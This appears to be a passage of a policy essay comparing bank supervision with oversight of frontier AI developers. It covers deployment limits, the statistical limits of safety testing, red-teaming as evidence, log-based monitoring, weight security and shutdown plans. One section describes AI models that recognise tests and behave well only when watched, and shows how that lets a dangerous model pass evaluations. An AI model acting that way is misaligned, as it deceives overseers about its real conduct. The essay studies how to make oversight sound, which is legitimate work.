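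Deployment limits compensate nobody, but they can stop the damage from getting that large. A developer might keep a model off the internet, restrict its tools or release it to a few customers first. Mehta proposes setting such limits through "safety buffers", in imitation of bank capital. One measure of a model's possible damage is

training compute × autonomy × reach,

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1 and compare the model with the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. Cutting its reach to 0.1 would lower the score to 8. Models with high scores would face stricter isolation, slower release or more independent audits. Because a confined model can gain reach quickly once someone connects it to other systems, the most capable models would never get a reach of zero.

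Another measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. Mehta's illustrative weights are 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for access through the public interface alone. So 1,000 hours by fully independent testers would count as 1,000 with full access and 200 with only the public interface. The measure is attractive because developers could earn looser limits by giving testers more access.

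But a developer would gain by underestimating its model's reach, just as a bank does by underestimating its borrowers' chance of default. Mehta would counter this with standard scoring tables, similar in purpose to the floor that limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Each developer would publish its own score beside the standard one.

A deeper problem is that no balance sheet shows how capable or safe an AI model is, whereas an accountant can check whether a bank has $8 billion of capital. Investors also constantly reprice a bank's debt, but not the danger an AI model poses. Mehta acknowledges both points and the resulting risk of false assurance, and says the scores need testing in exercises before anyone relies on them. The proposal reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that a high score predicts harm. A regulator could start with simple limits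 on what poorly understood models may do, and add formulas later if the formulas prove useful.

### What a clean test proves

A value-at-risk model is supposed to fail on 1% of days, so a year of trading can provide some evidence of its accuracy. But an AI developer may need to show that its model does something disastrous on fewer than one task in 100,000.

If a model fails on a share p of tasks, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

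(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage computer networks, uses the approximation under its usual name, the rule of three.

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
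| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Short questions that a computer can mark are cheap enough to ask 300,000 times, but realistic work costs more. If each trial gives an agent an hour-long job costing $20, 300,000 trials cost $6 million, and someone has to confirm that every job was free of failures. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.6 in 100,000. Even a result with no failures would offer limited reassurance about a model that performs 10 million tasks a day, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100 failures a day.

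The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often produce many variations on one situation, and a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined the results that several AI developers publish. It found that one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic and Google counted tasks on which a model had up to 30 attempts. These figures cannot be used directly in a formula for independent trials.

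Suppose a developer gets its 300,000 trials by running 300 tasks 1,000 times each. If the model always does the same thing on a given task, the developer really has 300 trials, and the bound is 1%, a thousand times weaker than it appears. If the outcomes for each task are only slightly correlated, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where N is the total, m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.05, the 300,000 trials are worth about 5,900, and the bound is roughly 1 in 2,000. And if no attempt fails, the results give the developer no way to estimate the correlation.

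Better statistics can help somewhat. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on failures that testers have not yet seen. The bound adapts to how much the results vary, but it treats trivial and catastrophic failures alike and does not yet cover groups of agents that depend on one another's output.

The best answer to the shortage of trials is to search for failures instead of waiting for them, much as the Fed runs stress tests instead of waiting for a recession. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how much a skilled search could add. Suppose attackers would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If they don't succeed, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because that result is nine times as likely with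 a safe model. If the dangerous model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on 1 in 2,000, a passive test would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence.

Kaur works for a security company's research lab, which has an interest in skilled attackers being valued, but the arithmetic is right. The 90% and 10% are invented for illustration, and the real figures are hard to know. If the team would succeed against nearly every model, safe or dangerous, its failure would prove very little. To measure a team's skill, an overseer would need to test the team on models with known faults.

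Kaur also defends using ordinary benchmarks to test for common harms. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%. If a model misbehaves on none of 520 prompts, the odds that it is the dangerous one fall by a factor of almost 14. If both rates were ten times lower, the same result would cut the odds by a factor of only 1.3. So a modest test can be good evidence that a model rarely gives rude answers but almost no evidence that it will never help someone build a weapon.

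### AI models that recognise a test

A bank's credit model produces the same estimate whether or not an examiner is watching, but some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, though how often varied with the model and the realism of the test.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously on 1% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well on all of those. It would fail only 0.05% of tests and have a 61% chance of passing 1,000 in a row. If it did, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate of dangerous behaviour at 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. If the model couldn't recognise tests, its chance of passing all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000.

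Kaur explains that if the model recognised every test, the results would all depend on one choice, how it behaves when it detects a test. More trials could not reveal how it behaves when it doesn't detect one. This is a more serious problem than the correlation between similar tasks, which a developer can reduce by writing more varied tasks.

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bank supervision offers a partial answer, because bankers react to examiners even though bank models do not. In Portugal, for example, banks changed their lending only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. Examiners deal with this by reading records that a bank creates for its own purposes, such as loan payment records and board reports. An embedded evaluator could likewise study logs of an AI model's real work inside the company. The model is less likely to behave as if it were being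 tested during that work, and the evaluator would see what it did with real tools and data.

This is one of the best arguments for continuous access, and it depends more on access to logs than on being on site. But the logs cover only past events, and probably won't include a rare disaster. If the model can detect that it is being monitored, it may also treat ordinary use as a test.

### Speed, expertise, security and repair

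A bank may use the same credit model for years, while an AI developer can produce an important new version of its model in weeks. Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, think periodic reports and inspections are already too slow for banks that use AI. They suggest linking supervisors' AI systems directly to the banks' systems, so that supervisors can test how the banks' systems respond. Evaluators at an AI developer could automate some of their monitoring in the same way, though METR's experience at OpenAI suggests they would still have to check what their AI tools reported.

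Danielsson and Uthemann also argue that penalties and lost bonuses do not deter an algorithm. This is less of a problem at an AI developer than at a bank, because a fine can influence the managers who decide how to train and restrict the model. A bank that buys its AI system from a supplier may be unable to explain or change it.

Reed and colleagues write that the developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and that the customers may not know those weaknesses. An examiner inside the developer would see only part of the danger from a model that thousands of other companies have adapted. Internal deployment is closer to banking, since the developer both builds and uses the model. Mehta would start supervision there, partly because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can.

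Governments struggle to match private pay in both industries, and the problem is probably worse in AI because so few people have trained the most capable models. Wills thinks governments can attract some of them by offering public service and real authority over important decisions. Bank supervision also offers a precedent for higher pay, since Congress lets the OCC set salaries outside the normal civil-service scale. The largest AI developers could easily afford fees like those banks pay to fund the OCC.

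Bank examiners may gain some of the expertise themselves, since American regulators have signalled closer scrutiny of how banks use AI, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). But checking how a bank controls an AI system it has bought is very different from judging whether a training run is producing a dangerous model.

Examining an AI developer also creates a greater security risk than examining a bank. A thief who copies an AI model's weights gets nearly everything needed to run it and can remove its safeguards, whereas copying a bank's loan model does not give the thief the loans. This risk strengthens the case for examining the weights on the developer's own machines.

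Officials could also misuse their access. Mehta warns that a government might use safety reports to watch companies' capabilities, demand hidden access to their products or punish firms that had fallen out of favour. The proposed protections include legal limits on how reported data can be used and a rule that the supervisor's powers expire unless the legislature renews them. Bank examiners have had similar powers for more than a century, but a government might be more tempted to misuse access to an AI developer's most capable models than access to a bank's loan files.

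Damage is sometimes easier to repair in AI than in banking, and sometimes impossible to repair. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers within minutes, much faster than a weak bank can raise capital. But it cannot recall weights that someone has stolen or published, or undo a death. When banks fail, regulators can close them, pay insured depositors and lend to other banks to stop a panic. Mehta points out that no authority could offer comparable help once a dangerous AI system had spread. Preventive controls are therefore more important in AI, and a long delay like Citigroup's is harder to tolerate.

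Large banks also have to write "living wills", plans for winding themselves up without bringing down other firms. Mehta proposes similar plans for shutting down an AI model. To write one before an emergency, a developer would have to find out which of its own systems, including those used for security, would stop working without the model. Writing the plan doesn't require agreement about how dangerous the model is.

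### Where the precedent carries over

| Feature | Large bank | AI developer | Does the precedent carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Eight holding companies under the Fed's fullest supervision | Three to six American companies at the frontier | Yes, while the number stays small |
| Inventory | Lists bank models, their uses and limits | Would list versions, tools, restrictions and internal uses | Yes |
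| Validation | Checks theory, monitors use and compares estimates with outcomes | Little theory to check, and frequent changes | In part, with new tests after each change |
| Internal challenge | Validators need standing to change a model | Safety staff need standing to stop training or a release | Yes, but they may need more outside support |
| Horizontal review | Shared loans and common reports make comparison possible | Few firms and no common reporting | In part, once developers run common tests |
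| Access to logs and staff | A legal right for examiners | Mostly by agreement with the company | The method does, but the legal right needs a new law |
| Reason to accept oversight | Charter and deposit insurance | No general licence or public guarantee | Only if a law creates a licence or another benefit |
| Who suffers first | Usually the bank and its owners | Possibly only outsiders | No, the definition of harm has to change |
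| Protection against error | Capital that accountants can check | Insurance, liability and deployment limits | Only in part |
| Evidence from testing | A year of results can test a 1% failure rate | Rare disasters may need hundreds of thousands of independent trials | For common failures only |
| Reaction to examination | Bankers may react, but bank models do not | The company and its AI models may both react | In part, through records of ordinary use |
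| Pace of change | A model may stay in use for years | Important versions can appear within weeks | Continuous access does, but slow escalation does not |
| Expertise and pay | Specialist examiners, paid for largely by fees at the OCC | Scarcer experts and strong competition for them | The funding method does, but the staff do not yet exist |
| Security | Leaks can expose customers or start a run | Stolen weights can give away the whole model | In part, with examination on the developer's machines |
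| Repair after failure | Regulators can close the bank and protect depositors | A hosted model can be switched off, but copied weights cannot be recalled | Only where the developer still controls the model |
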